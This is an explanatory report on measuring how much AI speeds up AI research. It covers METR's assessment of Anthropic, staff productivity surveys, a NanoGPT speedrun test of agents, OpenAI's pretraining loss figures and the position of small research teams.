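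This is an ingenious use of a bad measure, but it assumes that eight times as many lines of code are worth eight times as much. AI often writes longer code than people do, and it makes throwaway code easy to produce. If the new code is worth only three times the old output, the model gives a speedup of √3, or about 1.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Staff surveys have produced even higher figures, which are hard to take literally. Anthropic cited a fourfold gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one plain reading, the company would value having the AI no more and no less than having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic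 survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

### How much faster whole companies are moving

A company's overall rate of progress reflects what individual speed-ups leave out, such as meetings, queues for chips and failed ideas. METR had an unusual chance to measure this rate when Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026.

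Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's range for the true acceleration is wider, at 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers instead of replacing them.

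The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI's contribution, the rate would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). This matches what OpenAI's researchers said they would trade for their agents, though the agreement is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain.

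In informal polls over the same months, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company whose staff code 12 times faster could still make progress only twice as fast, as the calculation above shows.

METR's figure surprised many people who follow the subject. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic had said in August that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

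There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the causes. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and companies may improve faster on these than on ordinary work.

Progress can also speed up without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that most of the several capability measures it analyzed had already accelerated when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In those months, companies used more reinforcement learning and more computing when running the models. One measure, in which a model gets no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what happened at Anthropic, but a good new training method devised by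 people could produce a similar graph.

### Testing agents on a fixed research problem

Giving AI and people the same problem allows a cleaner comparison. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight data-centre chips. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps.

METR calculated what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people produce the same improvement for the money. AI is the better value only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two leading contributors estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed.

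Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal.

Anthropic's own test gives a very different impression. Tom's Hardware reports that the company regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

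The most likely explanation for the difference is the starting point. Dozens of people had already made the speedrun's code over 30 times faster, so the easy gains were gone, while Anthropic's code presumably still had plenty left. Agents may therefore be excellent at bringing ordinary code up to the best known standard but much worse at improving on that standard. However, the models in METR's test came before GPT-6, and later models have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. It would be risky to assume that they won't find a better training method.

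The speedrun has other limits as a guide to research. METR (2026) points out that the record contains only ideas that worked, and that the best tricks for a model with 124 million weights may not suit one a thousand times larger.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published something closer to a direct measure of how good its training is. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well each of its base models, the models that come out of pretraining, predicts code from the company's own software. The measure is the loss

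L = −average of log P(next token)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing major mathematical results had about 0.76.

These small differences per token multiply over a longer text. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 40% with GPT-4 to 47% with the newer model. For a line of ten tokens, the newer model assigns the correct line about 4.5 times the probability that GPT-4 did.

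Most of the improvement since GPT-3.5 came in 2026. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. The loss therefore fell by little more than 0.08 in about three years, then by around 0.15 in less than one year, very roughly six times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI made research six times faster. The comparison starts from a period when OpenAI made most of its progress by training models to reason, which this measure doesn't capture. The result also depends on which models are compared. Zvi observes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had already scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, so part of the 2026 improvement was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

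The losses may also not be comparable across models, because OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model will have a loss per token about 5% higher. The loss of a model as good as GPT-4 would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, hiding some of the progress made before 2026. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

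Even so, the recent fall is real. Microsoft tested its own base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so at least one other company has reached this range.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The company is in the best position to know, and has little reason to play down its own agents. It also says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. Pachocki thinks a sudden run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because AI's progress in mathematics was just as sudden. If that happens, the people who run the experiments may no longer design the training.

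The number of experiments is also hard to interpret. Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran a record number in August 2026, but Help Net Security notes that researchers had gained more computing power as well as better agents.

### Small teams and new ideas

All these measurements come from programmers maintaining existing software, volunteers refining a known method, or large companies improving language models. The direct route may depend instead on a small team working on a learning algorithm that nobody has tried. The tools probably help such a team less with its main difficulty.

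Suppose the ten-week project instead consists of five weeks working out what to try, two and a half weeks of coding, two weeks of running experiments and reading results, and half a week of waiting. If AI makes everything except the thinking and the waiting ten times faster, the project takes just under six weeks. That is 1.7 times faster, compared with 2.7 times for the earlier version. A team with a new idea may also have no good way to test it early, whereas an agent improving a language model can try a thousand changes and keep those that lower the loss.

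Large laboratories can also spend more on agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Ineffable Intelligence could afford this, but a university group couldn't. The best agents may not be for sale. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October and used them internally.

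Small teams do have some advantages. Three people with a theory about the brain but no engineer among them could use an agent to build a working simulator, and so start a project they otherwise never would. If their experiments fit on a few chips, they hardly have to wait for computing time. The speedrun shows how much such small experiments can achieve. Its gain of more than thirtyfold equals about 350 improvements of 1%, which at 16 hours each would take one person less than three years. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights that METR's analysis counts as a breakthrough.

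People invented Muon early in the contest, before agents could do much of the work. Coding agents would have let its inventors test it sooner, along with the many ideas that failed. That helps any team with plenty of ideas, but a team still missing the important one would mostly rule out its other ideas faster.
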